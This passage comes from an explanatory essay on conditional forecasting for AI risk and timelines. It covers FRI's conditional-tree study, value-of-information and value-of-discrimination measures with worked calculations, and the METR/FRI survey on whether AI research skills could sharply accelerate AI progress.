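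FRI's questions were also posted on Manifold, where *Conditional on the following events* collected extinction forecasts for both branches of each indicator, apparently from only two traders. They put extinction at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they did not. For the revenue indicator, they put it at 13% if revenue doubled and 5% if it did not. An unconditional forecast has to lie between the two conditional forecasts for each indicator, so only 13% is consistent with both pairs, and it requires that the shutdown certainly won't happen and that revenue certainly will double.

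Each pair on the two platforms conditions on a single indicator. To estimate the risk if two indicators both occurred, readers would have to choose their own rule for combining the pairs, and the obvious rule can give a very inaccurate estimate.

### An invented tree for a timeline milestone

A tree about a timeline milestone can start from a much higher probability than one about extinction. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of an FRI panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition requires AI to outperform highly skilled professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. An indicator can raise an 80% forecast by a factor of at most 1.25, whereas one superforecaster in the tree study would have raised a 0.1% forecast of extinction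 a hundredfold. A timeline tree therefore needs an earlier deadline for its milestone, or a distribution of dates at the end of each path. The experts' median date for AGI, if it arrives by 2100, was 2050.

The useful indicators change too. On average, the superforecasters thought that human-machine intelligence parity by 2040 would not change the risk of extinction, but parity by then would almost answer a question about the date of AGI. The shutdown of a power-seeking AI might be more relevant to how dangerous AI is than to how soon it arrives. An indicator's deadline also has to fall well before the milestone might occur, so a question about 2050 wouldn't help someone who expects AGI in 2035.

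The following tree is an invented example. The milestone, Y, is that AI can do nearly all paid work by 2040. The first indicator, X1, is that AI companies take in $1 trillion a year by the end of 2028. The second, X2, is that robots do a tenth of the world's warehouse work by the end of 2032. A forecaster gives X1 a 50% chance. The same forecaster gives X2 a 60% chance if X1 occurs and a 20% chance if it does not.

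| X1 | X2 | Probability of the path | P(Y) on that path | Path and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Yes | No | 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% | 30% | 6% |
| No | Yes | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% | 40% | 4% |
| No | No | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% | 10% | 4% |
| Total | | 100% | | 32% |

The unconditional forecast is 32%. At the end of 2028 it will rise to 48% if X1 has occurred (24 points out of 50) or fall to 16% if X1 has not. After 2032 it will take one of the four values in the table.

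Now suppose the forecaster has only the two conditional pairs. The forecast is 48% if X1 occurs and 55% if X2 occurs (22 points out of 40). To combine them as if they were independent pieces of evidence, one works with odds, the probability of the milestone divided by the probability of its absence:

- The starting odds are 0.32/0.68, or 0.47.
- X1 alone raises the odds to 0.48/0.52, or 0.92, which is a factor of 1.96.
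- X2 alone raises them to 0.55/0.45, or 1.22, which is a factor of 2.60.
- Both factors together give 0.47 × 1.96 × 2.60, or about 2.40, which is a probability of 71%.

The tree gives 60%, 11 points lower than the independent calculation, which counts some of the evidence twice. X2 by itself is strong evidence partly because, if it occurs, there is a 75% chance that X1 did too. A forecaster who already knows about X1 has taken that into account, so X2 raises the odds only from 0.92 to 1.5, a factor of 1.63. The same mistake makes the independent calculation too low when neither indicator occurs. It gives about 7.5%, while the tree gives 10%.

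Multiplying relative risks is even worse. X1 multiplies the probability by 1.5 and X2 by 1.72, so together they would raise it from 32% to 83%. The two shortcuts give nearly the same answer for outcomes as unlikely as the superforecasters considered extinction, because odds and probabilities are then almost equal, but not for timeline milestones.

The price of getting this right is the number of scenarios, which doubles with every indicator. A tree with ten indicators has 1,024.

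### What went wrong in FRI's study

The default dates of 2030, 2050 and 2070 came from an earlier FRI forecasting tournament. They were too late for interviewees who expected rapid progress, which made some interviews less useful. The interviewers began letting people choose their own dates, but 24 of the 29 first indicators on the interviewees' paths still had dates from 2030 to 2032. This would be a bigger problem for a study of timelines, because the indicators from people with the shortest timelines would resolve first.

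Interviewees also tended to propose dramatic, improbable events rather than milder, likelier ones. McCaslin and colleagues think their interview technique may have encouraged this. In their sample script, the interviewer asks which event would "most" change the interviewee's probability, which invites catastrophes as answers. The 10% minimum did little to prevent this, since experts sometimes consider dangerous events in their field much likelier than superforecasters do. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a higher minimum might work better, and their question writers sometimes dropped conditions to make an indicator more probable.

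The stand-ins' ratings of the 2030 questions had a strong negative correlation with the experts' own. An indicator about AI systems buying goods on their own, one of the two picked at random from the bottom half, ranked second among the experts' seven questions for 2030. The stand-ins did moderately well on the later questions, but so few experts answered each question that neither result is firm. Still, the screening may have removed better questions than it kept. The one-minute forecasts also had problems. Every superforecaster's quick answers implied that deep learning revenue was worthless as an indicator of extinction, yet it ranked second among the 2030 indicators in the longer survey.

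This process took a great deal of labor and produced 13 fully rated questions from the interviews. The experts were happy to suggest indicators but much less willing to forecast on them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per interview, and possibly handing some of the work to language models or a paid crowd. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, also finds that experts are scarce and expensive to consult. It recommends putting any AI-simulated experts through a structured process like the ones for human experts. FRI's experience with human stand-ins is a good reason to compare simulated experts with real ones before relying on the simulated ones.

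### Giving each expert a separate model

A conditional tree shows the experts' probabilities but not their reasons. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s summary of the study, a reader, Will Aldred, asked why the experts thought AI taking away people's votes or money would nearly double the risk of extinction, when such an event might instead frighten governments into acting. FRI could only suggest explanations, such as the small number of experts or the difficulty of recovering from that kind of event. In an earlier FRI project with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed about AI risk, the worried participants did expect a series of escalating disasters to lower the risk, mostly because people would respond.

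Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the FRI report, and Rajashree Agrawal worked on a method meant to bring out this reasoning. Hickman's essay *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* (2025) describes it. The expert forecasts both branches of an event related to the ultimate question, asks "why do I think this?" about that event, and adds the events it depends on. The expert then does the same for each added event, for as many levels as seem useful. The result is a graph of which events the expert thinks depend on which others.

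FRI also began its interviews with each person's own indicators, but it then surveyed everyone with the same set of questions. Hickman and Agrawal would keep each person's graph separate and have people forecast on each other's. They argue that people often disagree because they think in different "primitives", or basic concepts. One person might see two questions about how governments handle crises as nearly the same, because both depend on how competent institutions are. Another might think of the crises separately and need both answers. In the invented timeline tree, a forecaster who treats revenue and warehouse robots as two signs of the same demand for AI would learn little from the second after seeing the first, while one who thinks robots face separate engineering problems would learn more.

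Unlike FRI, Hickman and Agrawal do not make forecasters revise inconsistent answers. Their approach makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement but harder to summarize a group's forecasts, because graphs with different events share no set of scenarios to average.

Settling the structure before the probabilities is an older idea. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018) argues that experts should first describe in ordinary language how the parts of a problem are connected, because collecting probabilities is slow and expensive and a poor structure wastes the effort. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* (2022) also starts with structure, dividing a broad issue into "drivers" and then into measurable "signals" that forecasters can predict. Analysts and managers decide afterwards how the forecasts fit together. This requires far less of forecasters than 16 scenarios,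 but analysts must judge how the signals overlap.

Hickman and Agrawal tested part of their approach at Manifest 2023, a forecasting conference. Half the participants wrote indicator questions for a hard question, such as what share of the world's married couples will be same-sex in 2050, and the other half judged them by forecasting. The participants also judged questions from a version of GPT-3.5 that Hickman and Agrawal had trained for the task, and they did not know which questions came from the model. On average, the model's questions scored as more informative than the humans'.

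That test was very small, and larger ones have been less encouraging about using language models to reduce the work of writing indicators. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) had eight models write indicators for 293 prediction market questions and measured how far the market price moved when each indicator resolved. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) found that the indicators models named in advance had little relation to the points on which their own forecasts later differed.

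## Measuring how much an indicator would tell us

McCaslin and colleagues at FRI ranked their candidate questions by value of information (VOI), which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. VOI weights the update in each branch by the probability of that branch, because a forecaster may be almost sure that the event behind a large update will never happen. In economics, the term usually means the amount a decision maker would pay for a piece of information before choosing, but FRI's measure doesn't involve a choice or money.

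### Uncertainty before and after the answer

The calculation starts with entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. For a yes-or-no question with probability p, it is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50% and falls to zero as p approaches 0% or 100%. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) points out that entropy also equals the logarithmic penalty that forecasters expect if their probability is correct.

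Let X be the indicator and Y the ultimate question. The unconditional forecast of Y is p, and the forecasts in the two branches are q₁ if X occurs and q₀ if it does not. VOI is the expected fall in entropy when the indicator resolves:

VOI = H(p) − [P(X) × H(q₁) + P(not X) × H(q₀)]

Christiano's forecast about the mathematical olympiad supplies all the numbers.

| | Probability of this case | Forecast of transformative AI by 2040 | Entropy |
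|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | | 25% | 0.811 bits |
| AI wins gold | 8% | 40% | 0.971 bits |
| No gold | 92% | 23.7% | 0.790 bits |

The expected entropy after the answer is 0.08 × 0.971 + 0.92 × 0.790, or 0.804 bits. The VOI is therefore about 0.007 bits.

A gold medal would have left Christiano more uncertain, because 40% is closer to 50% than 25% is. Entropy can rise in one branch, but if the forecasts obey the averaging rule, its average over both branches cannot exceed the starting value.

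### The same quantity as mutual information

Mutual information measures how far two events are from being independent. VOI turns out to be the mutual information between the indicator and the ultimate question. To see this, write both entropies as sums over the four combinations of answers, where x is one answer to the indicator and y one answer to the ultimate question:

- H(p) = −Σ P(x, y) × log₂ P(y)
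- Expected entropy after the answer = −Σ P(x, y) × log₂ P(y|x)

The first line uses the averaging rule to split each probability of y between the two branches. Subtracting the second line from the first, and replacing P(y|x) with P(x, y) / P(x), gives

VOI = Σ P(x, y) × log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

This is the definition of mutual information. If the events are independent, the fraction is 1 in every term and the VOI is zero. The formula is also symmetric, so swapping the indicator and the ultimate question doesn't change the VOI.

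Grouping the four terms by branch gives the version that FRI uses:

VOI = P(X) × KL(q₁‖p) + P(not X) × KL(q₀‖p)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different one probability distribution is from another. For a yes-or-no question,

KL(q‖p) = q × log₂(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₂[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

*Scoring Alternative Forecast Distributions* (2018) describes the divergence as the amount by which a forecaster with probability q expects to outscore someone with probability p under the logarithmic rule. VOI is the improvement in score that forecasters expect from updating on the indicator over keeping their old forecast. For Christiano, the gold branch contributes 0.08 × 0.078 bits and the other branch 0.92 × 0.0007 bits, so about 91% of the VOI comes from the gold branch, which he thought unlikely.

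In a footnote, McCaslin and colleagues equate the divergence with the fall in entropy inside a single branch. The two are equal only when averaged across branches. In Christiano's gold branch, for example, the divergence is 0.078 bits, while entropy rises by 0.160 bits.

The two formulas also give different results when the forecasts break the averaging rule. FRI avoids the problem by asking only for the forecast if the indicator occurs and calculating the forecast if it doesn't. The method in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* keeps inconsistent forecasts, so it can assign value to an irrelevant indicator. Suppose an expert starts at 10%, then considers some event and forecasts 13% whether or not it happens. Learning the outcome would not change the expert's forecast, yet the divergence from the original 10% gives the event a VOI of 0.0067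 bits, about as much as Christiano's gold medal.

### Percent of maximum

The most valuable question anyone could ask is the ultimate question itself, whose answer would remove all the uncertainty. The maximum VOI is therefore H(p), and

Percent of maximum VOI = VOI / H(p)

Christiano's 0.00685 bits are about 0.8% of 0.811. Ann, who gave the indicator an even chance and would move from 30% to either 50% or 10%, gets 16.7%. Ben, who would stay at 30%, gets zero. The medal's score is low mainly because Christiano gave a gold medal only an 8% chance. With that chance, it could have scored only 22% even if he had been certain that a gold medal meant transformative AI by 2040.

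An indicator's value can also be measured by how much it would help a gambler. According to *Who has the best probabilities?*, if a gambler bets optimally, the expected logarithm of the factor by which their money grows is the divergence between their probabilities and the bookmaker's. Suppose a bookmaker offers fair odds on transformative AI at Christiano's 25%, and a gambler who shares his forecasts learns the olympiad result before betting. The gambler's geometric average gain would be about 0.5%, compared with 75% for a gambler who knew whether transformative AI would arrive.

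Dividing by the maximum matters most when forecasters start with very different probabilities. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reported on FRI's earlier project with 22 participants, whose ultimate question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. A forecaster who puts that probability at 25% has about 70 times as much uncertainty to resolve as one who puts it at 0.1%, so the raw VOI of any question will usually be much higher for the first forecaster.

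Rosenberg and colleagues chose a logarithmic measure partly because they consider a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often more significant than one from 15% to 18%. Their measure ranks the first change higher because it divides the divergence by its maximum, the starting entropy. Without that division, the second change would rank higher, since its divergence is about 0.0048 bits and the first's is about 0.0006. As shares of the starting entropy, the divergences are 4.9% for the first change and 0.8% for the second.

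### One answer that decided a ranking

Among the indicators for 2030, FRI's superforecasters gave the highest average score, 3.55%, to AI restrictions on voting, movement or money. Most of that score came from one superforecaster, who gave the indicator only a 0.5% chance of occurring but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it did.

The chance of both events is 0.005 × 10%, or 0.05%, which is half of the person's total risk. The averaging rule puts the forecast in the other branch at 0.05%. The calculation is then:

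- Entropy before the answer: 0.01141 bits
- Expected entropy after it: 0.005 × 0.4690 + 0.995 × 0.00623 = 0.00855 bits
- VOI: 0.00286 bits, or 25% of the maximum

The average is 3.55%, so the other seven must have averaged only about 0.5%. Three of them would not have updated at all, and one would have lowered the forecast. Four other indicators for 2030 had group averages above 0.5%.

McCaslin and colleagues concluded that the extreme answer was probably genuine, not a misplaced decimal point. They kept the arithmetic mean because an unusual opinion in a small sample may represent a real group in a larger population. But this superforecaster's opinion was unstable. In the one-minute forecasts two months earlier, their answers gave the same indicator, with the same wording, a score of 1.8%. The score for the indicator about pathogens able to cause extinction fell instead, from 43% to 1.2%,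 although its wording had changed in between.

The researchers also calculated scores that adjust for each person's tendency to give high or low ratings. The pathogen indicator ranked first for 2030 on that measure. They describe it as the question that superforecasters most agreed was informative, though nobody's score for it in the longer survey exceeded 5.2%.

### Interview questions against popular ones

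FRI wanted to know whether its expensive interviews had produced better questions than forecasting platforms already offered. After the main survey, seven of the eight superforecasters rated eight more questions from Metaculus and Manifold and two more from the interviews, bringing the totals to 10 platform questions and 13 interview questions. The researchers had picked the platform questions mostly for their large numbers of users.

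Among questions resolving by about 2030, those from the interviews scored on average nine times as high as those from the platforms (p = .025). For questions resolving later, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 interview questions scored above every platform question. However, no two questions in the main survey differed significantly from each other. After correction for the number of comparisons, every p-value among the superforecasters was 1.

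The unusual answer about votes and money affects this result too. If that indicator had scored 0.5%, the advantage for 2030 would have been roughly sixfold. The selection was also uneven, because most of the interview questions had reached the survey after being rated highly in an earlier round, and these same superforecasters had rated many of them. The two interview questions that FRI drew at random from the bottom half of that round scored 0.02% and 0.26%, about the same as the platform questions. The evidence therefore supports the whole process of interviewing, writing and screening better than it supports interviews alone. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that people on platforms write questions about events that interest them, not to inform a forecast of extinction.

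The table gives the average percent of maximum VOI for selected indicators.

| Indicator | Source | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is poor, by 2050 | Interview | 6.34% | Not asked |
| AI restricts many people's voting, movement or money by 2030 | Interview | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years to 2030 | Interview | 1.68% | 0.64% |
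| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI by 2050 | Interview | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens judged feasible by 2030 | Interview | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| High AI spending with poor prospects for safety by 2070 | Interview | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned AGI exists by 2070 | Interview | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| AI passes the Kurzweil–Kapor Turing test before 2030 | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |
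| AI systems buy goods on their own by 2030 | Interview | 0.02% | 0.98% |

Questions about what AI can do scored especially low among the superforecasters. The Kurzweil–Kapor test comes from a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor, in which judges hold two-hour text conversations with a computer and three people. The superforecasters gave the computer a 43% chance of passing by 2030, but the question scored low because a pass would not have changed their extinction forecasts much. The question about an AI that can answer questions about a whole novel scored 0.05%, and those about an AI-made feature film and a language model that beats a top grandmaster at chess both rounded to zero.

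### Where experts and superforecasters differ

The experts' favorite indicator was the absence of an aligned AGI, a system with broad abilities that also passes tests of whether it does what people intend. They thought extinction more likely if no such system existed by 2070. The superforecasters, on average, thought it slightly less likely in that case. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this absence as a sign that there might be no AGI at all.

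A Metaculus question on human-machine parity ranked third of 13 among the experts and twelfth among the superforecasters. The large advantage of interview questions over platform questions therefore reflects what superforecasters value. FRI did not ask the experts to make the full comparison.

The experts also expected to learn much more from later indicators. Those for 2050 to 2070, together with parity by 2040, averaged 5.9% of the maximum, compared with 0.63% for those resolving by 2030 (p = .043). The superforecasters' averages hardly differed, at 1.5% and 1.2% for the interview questions. So the indicators that the experts expected to be most informative would resolve decades too late to help with a decision now.

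Rosenberg and colleagues found a similar division among their participants. The 11 people worried about AI most valued questions about alignment and the views of alignment researchers, while the 11 skeptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and AI systems seen seeking power. The median score for a person's own best question was 5.29% in the worried group and 9.53% among the skeptics. But no single question resolving by 2030 had a median above 2.43% in the worried group or 1.15% among the skeptics, because people within each group gave their highest scores to different questions. Taking each person's highest score from more than 30 rough ones also favors scores that are too high by chance.

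A group's average forecasts cannot replace its members' individual scores. On average, the experts gave AI restrictions on voting, movement or money a 37% chance and would have multiplied their extinction forecasts by 1.9 if these happened. A forecaster with exactly those views and the experts' average extinction forecast of 17% would score 10% of the maximum, about eight times the experts' actual average score.

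### Value of discrimination

A person can learn a lot from an indicator without coming any closer to agreement with someone else. FRI uses value of discrimination (VOD) to measure how much two forecasters' disagreement should shrink once the indicator resolves.

The first step is to measure the disagreement. For forecasts a and b, FRI adds the divergences in both directions, which gives a symmetric distance:

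D(a, b) = KL(a‖b) + KL(b‖a) = (a − b) × log { [a/(1 − a)] / [b/(1 − b)] }

The sum combines what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. VOD compares the distance now with the expected distance later:

VOD = D(a, b) − [w × D(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × D(a₀, b₀)]

Here a₁ and b₁ are the forecasts if the indicator occurs, and a₀ and b₀ are those if it does not. The two people may also disagree about the probability of the indicator, so w is a compromise whose odds are the geometric mean of their odds, √(A's odds × B's odds). Dividing VOD by D(a, b) gives the percent of maximum VOD, which is the share of the present disagreement that the indicator should remove.

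Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the formula with Alice, who is 99% sure that AGI will arrive, and Bob, who gives it 1%. Alice puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% with or without AGI. Bob puts it at 1%, made up of 60% if AGI arrives and 0.4% if it does not. In base-10 logarithms:

- Their disagreement now is 1.28.
- If AGI arrives, both are at 60% and the disagreement is zero.
- If it does not, the disagreement grows to about 1.5.
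- The geometric mean of odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is 1, so w is 50%.
- VOD is about 0.52, or 40% of the starting disagreement.

Alice would learn nothing about the catastrophe from the answer, so her VOI is zero and all the convergence comes from Bob changing his forecast. The result also depends on the compromise probability. The disagreement should almost vanish under Alice's probability but grow by about 0.2 under Bob's, because he expects to see no AGI and to become even less worried.

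VOD is negative when the indicator should increase two people's disagreement. Ann and Ben both start at 30%, so their disagreement is zero. Once the indicator resolves, their disagreement will be 0.24 or 0.39 bits, depending on the outcome, which gives a VOD of −0.32 bits. This can't be expressed as a percentage of their starting disagreement, which is zero.

The question that would best bring the two sides of the debate over catastrophe closer together was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that, for the median pair of one worried participant and one skeptic, learning the answer would narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

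### Expected learning and actual learning

VOI depends entirely on the forecaster's own probabilities, so someone who is badly mistaken about how an indicator relates to extinction can still give it a high score. To show how much the scores depend on whose probabilities are used, Rosenberg and colleagues combined the skeptics' updates with the worried group's probabilities for the indicators. For METR's question, this raised the skeptics' median VOI more than a hundredfold, because the worried group gave a higher probability to the outcome that would change the skeptics' forecasts more.

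The same person's scores also change between rounds. Across the 2030 questions, the correlation between superforecasters' scores in the one-minute round and in the longer survey was 0.03. It was 0.99 for questions about 2050 to 2070, although one person's very high score for the indicator about mass deaths may explain much of that. Some of the changes could come from having more time to think, in which case the later scores are better. With only one careful round, we can't tell how much the scores would change in a third round.

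A question may have an accurate, high score and still explain little. The skeptics' top question was whether superforecasters would become much more worried about extinction by 2030. The worried group's top question among those resolving by 2030 was whether leading alignment researchers would become much less worried about catastrophe. People reasonably expect to learn from peers they trust, but these indicators don't identify the evidence that would change those peers' minds.

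### A different ultimate question

An indicator's score for extinction cannbe reused for a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability. For example, the superforecasters gave human-machine parity by 2040 a 53% chance. Suppose one of them also gives AGI by 2045 a 60% chance, rising to 95% if parity comes by 2040. By the averaging rule, the chance of AGI by 2045 is about 21% if parity does not come by 2040. Parity would then score 49% of the maximum on this invented timeline question, compared with the 0.14% it scored for extinction based on the superforecasters' answers.

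Economic growth may have lost value in the same way. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about US growth averaging at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030, and the median VOI was zero in both groups. Some participants thought 4% was unremarkable by past standards. One wrote that large gains from AI could be a good sign, because useful systems must be at least partly aligned, or a bad one, because those systems would be more capable. These two effects can cancel out in a forecast of catastrophe, even though large gains would still point to faster AI progress. Low VOI scores are therefore no reason to drop capability questions from a list of signposts for timelines.

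### Near-certain events and rare alarms

VOI can never exceed the indicator's own entropy, so an event that forecasters consider almost certain, or almost impossible, usually scores close to zero. Keeping Christiano's forecasts in the two branches but varying the probability of a gold medal shows the effect:

| Probability of gold | Percent of maximum VOI |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| 99% | 0.09% |

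When the forecaster puts the chance of winning gold at 99%, a failure would still lower the forecast of transformative AI from about 40% to 24%, but the score is tiny because that failure is so unlikely. A score also goes out of date as the indicator becomes more or less likely, and it drops to zero once everyone knows the outcome.

A rare event's low score is appropriate when choosing which questions to forecast, but the event may still belong on a list of warning signs because of how much it would change forecasts if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore listed "red flags" and "green flags" separately, ranking events by the size of the update regardless of probability. One red flag for the skeptics was a pair of AI disasters with large and increasing numbers of deaths. The skeptics' median forecasts were a 0.25% chance of this happening by 2030, and a 1.3% risk of catastrophe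 if it did, compared with 0.1% if it did not. This red flag's median score was 0.01% of the maximum.

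## Expert panels' conditional forecasts of faster AI progress

The superforecasters in FRI's tree study saw little connection between what AI can do and the risk of extinction. In August 2025, METR published the results of a later pilot survey, conducted with FRI, that linked AI capabilities to the speed of AI progress, a question closer to AI timelines. Forecasters estimated the chance of a sharp acceleration, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached various levels of skill at AI research.

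METR wanted to know how to interpret tests of AI systems' research skill. Systems that can do the work of AI researchers might speed up the development of their successors. Some economic models predict that years of progress at the present rate would then take months. Other people expect a much smaller effect, so experts could disagree about how alarming the same test result is.

Eight experts and ten superforecasters took part. METR invited experts who had done technical research in AI or had experience forecasting it. Only one had a doctorate in computer science, and METR warns that the group does not represent AI experts in general.

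### Measuring progress by effective compute

METR and FRI measured progress by the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of calculation that goes into a model (its compute) with improvements in methods. The growth between an earlier and a later model is the factor by which developers limited to the methods of the earlier date would have to increase compute to match the later model, given about three months to adapt those methods to a larger scale. For example, if the later model used twice as much compute, and its methods needed half as much compute for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

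The milestone was for effective compute to grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Progress that used to take a year would then take four months.

Tripling the speed in this sense means cubing the yearly growth factor. If effective compute grew by an average factor of g a year, it grew by g⁶ in six years, and two years at g³ a year give the same total. Suppose compute grew fourfold a year and methods became three times as efficient each year. The threefold figure is in line with the estimates collected in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Effective compute then grew 12-fold a year, or about three million-fold in six years. Meeting the milestone would take growth of 1,728-fold a year. If compute still grew only fourfold a year, methods would have to become 432 times as efficient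 each year.

The deadline makes this harder. The last two-year period that counts is 2027 and 2028, and METR's conditions concern what AI can do by 2027. If AI matched human researchers only at the end of 2027, and progress continued at the old pace until then, five years' worth of growth would have to happen in 2028 alone.

Someone also has to decide when two very different models perform equally well. Researchers have often used perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't capture improvements such as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR and FRI therefore imagined a panel of experts who would use benchmarks and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value. The panel's judgments are hard to predict because no such panel exists yet.

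Another difficulty is that a better method can improve efficiency more at a larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in one that uses 100,000 times as much compute. METR's definition compares old and new methods at the scale needed to match the newer model. A six-year comparison covers a much larger change of scale than a two-year one, so these gains could increase the 2018 to 2024 total and make the milestone harder to reach.

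### Which results would change the forecasts

Both groups thought a threefold acceleration was possible but unlikely. They thought it was least likely to come from the physical supply of compute and most likely to come from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers teach it to reason, write code and follow instructions.

| Assumption | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
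|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |
| AI beats humans on the day-long RE-Bench tasks | Little change | Little change |
| A panel of experts agrees that AI can replace human researchers | Over 50% | Some much more skeptical |

If AI becomes competitive on month-long projects, the gap between the groups' forecasts shrinks from 12 points to 2.5, almost entirely because the superforecasters' forecast changes. METR concludes that seeing whether this happens would resolve most of the disagreement, but that is true only if it does happen. Suppose, to use invented probabilities, that a superforecaster with the median views gives the condition a 25% chance and an expert gives it 50%. By the averaging rule, if the condition isn't met, the superforecaster would be at 4.7% and the expert at 19.5%, almost 15 points apart. Before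 the answer is known, the superforecaster should therefore expect the gap to shrink only from 12 points to about 11.8, and the expert should expect it to shrink to about 8.7.

The experts' half-point change is also ambiguous. They may have thought the condition so likely that assuming it added little, or they may have doubted that it would cause a threefold acceleration in time. Their forecast was much higher when they assumed a panel's consensus, which suggests that they distinguished between AI beating researchers on a set of projects and AI being able to replace them.

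### Why RE-Bench was a poor signpost

RE-Bench is a set of machine learning research tasks that take a human expert about a day. The condition was a score of 1.4, which one participant described as roughly the average of the best human scores. Many participants already expected AI to reach that score by 2027, so learning that it had could change their forecasts only slightly. If a forecaster gives AI a 90% chance of reaching the score and gives the milestone an 8% chance, learning that AI reached the score can raise the milestone's probability to at most 8.9%, even if the milestone is impossible without that score.

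Some participants also doubted that a high RE-Bench score would mean much. One put the chance of reaching it at 50% or more but expected some training to the test, since the tasks are few and do not change. Another thought that speeding up AI research a lot would take novelty and open-ended planning, which RE-Bench hardly measures. If a high score is poor evidence of faster AI progress, it would be a weak indicator even if the chance of reaching it were 50%.

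A year later, in July, METR (2026) described the same problem across the field. It noted that most good benchmarks for improving AI training methods had no human baseline or one of only 8 or 40 hours, and that an agent might solve "textbook" problems without being able to improve the highly optimized methods at leading companies.

METR takes the contrast between RE-Bench and month-long projects as partial evidence that the length of the tasks an AI can do predicts whether it can automate research. But the hypothetical projects were also more novel and open-ended than the RE-Bench tasks. A month-long task with a clear goal and automatic scoring might have changed the forecasts no more than RE-Bench did.

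### The disagreement about social effects

METR also asked how a threefold acceleration would affect the world. It chose four extreme events as signs of explosive growth or instability, including global energy use doubling or halving within a year and disasters on the scale of COVID. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%.

Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI progress, and the gap between them did not close. Equal proportional increases widen the gap in percentage points. For example, if both groups doubled their forecasts, 0.4% would become 0.8% and 20% would become 40%.

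The participants' written reasons suggest that the two groups disagreed about what would follow from the acceleration. The experts generally took it to imply AGI, which they expected to transform energy use. The superforecasters were divided over whether it implied AGI, and they thought that technical limits, physical limits and human intervention would prevent the extreme events even if it did. A condition about the speed of AI progress cannot settle this disagreement, so a more useful indicator would be an early economic or physical effect of AI that one group expects and the other does not.

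These medians are fragile. On several questions, individual participants differed by several orders of magnitude, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

### Where the conditions stand in December 2026

AI has very probably passed the RE-Bench mark, as many of the forecasters expected. Evaluators now need to measure AI on tasks that take people well over a day. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in its original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

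The open-ended tasks give some evidence against the condition about month-long projects. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the new AI evaluations that models designed useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Their progress remains fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. These tests covered public models, and AI companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the condition may be closer to being met than the results suggest.

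The most detailed evidence on AI replacing human researchers comes from Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation in which Anthropic's model Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027, which implies that people still lead it now.

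The milestone requires six years' worth of progress in two years, and twice the old speed would bring only four. If progress in 2027 were at twice the old speed, 2028 would need four times the old speed. But METR's comparison at Anthropic uses 2024 and 2025 as its baseline, while the pilot uses 2018 to 2024, and progress may already have sped up by the later period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. If the pace of progress for the best models had doubled in 2024 and again in late 2025, it would now be four times the original trend, which is faster than the milestone requires.

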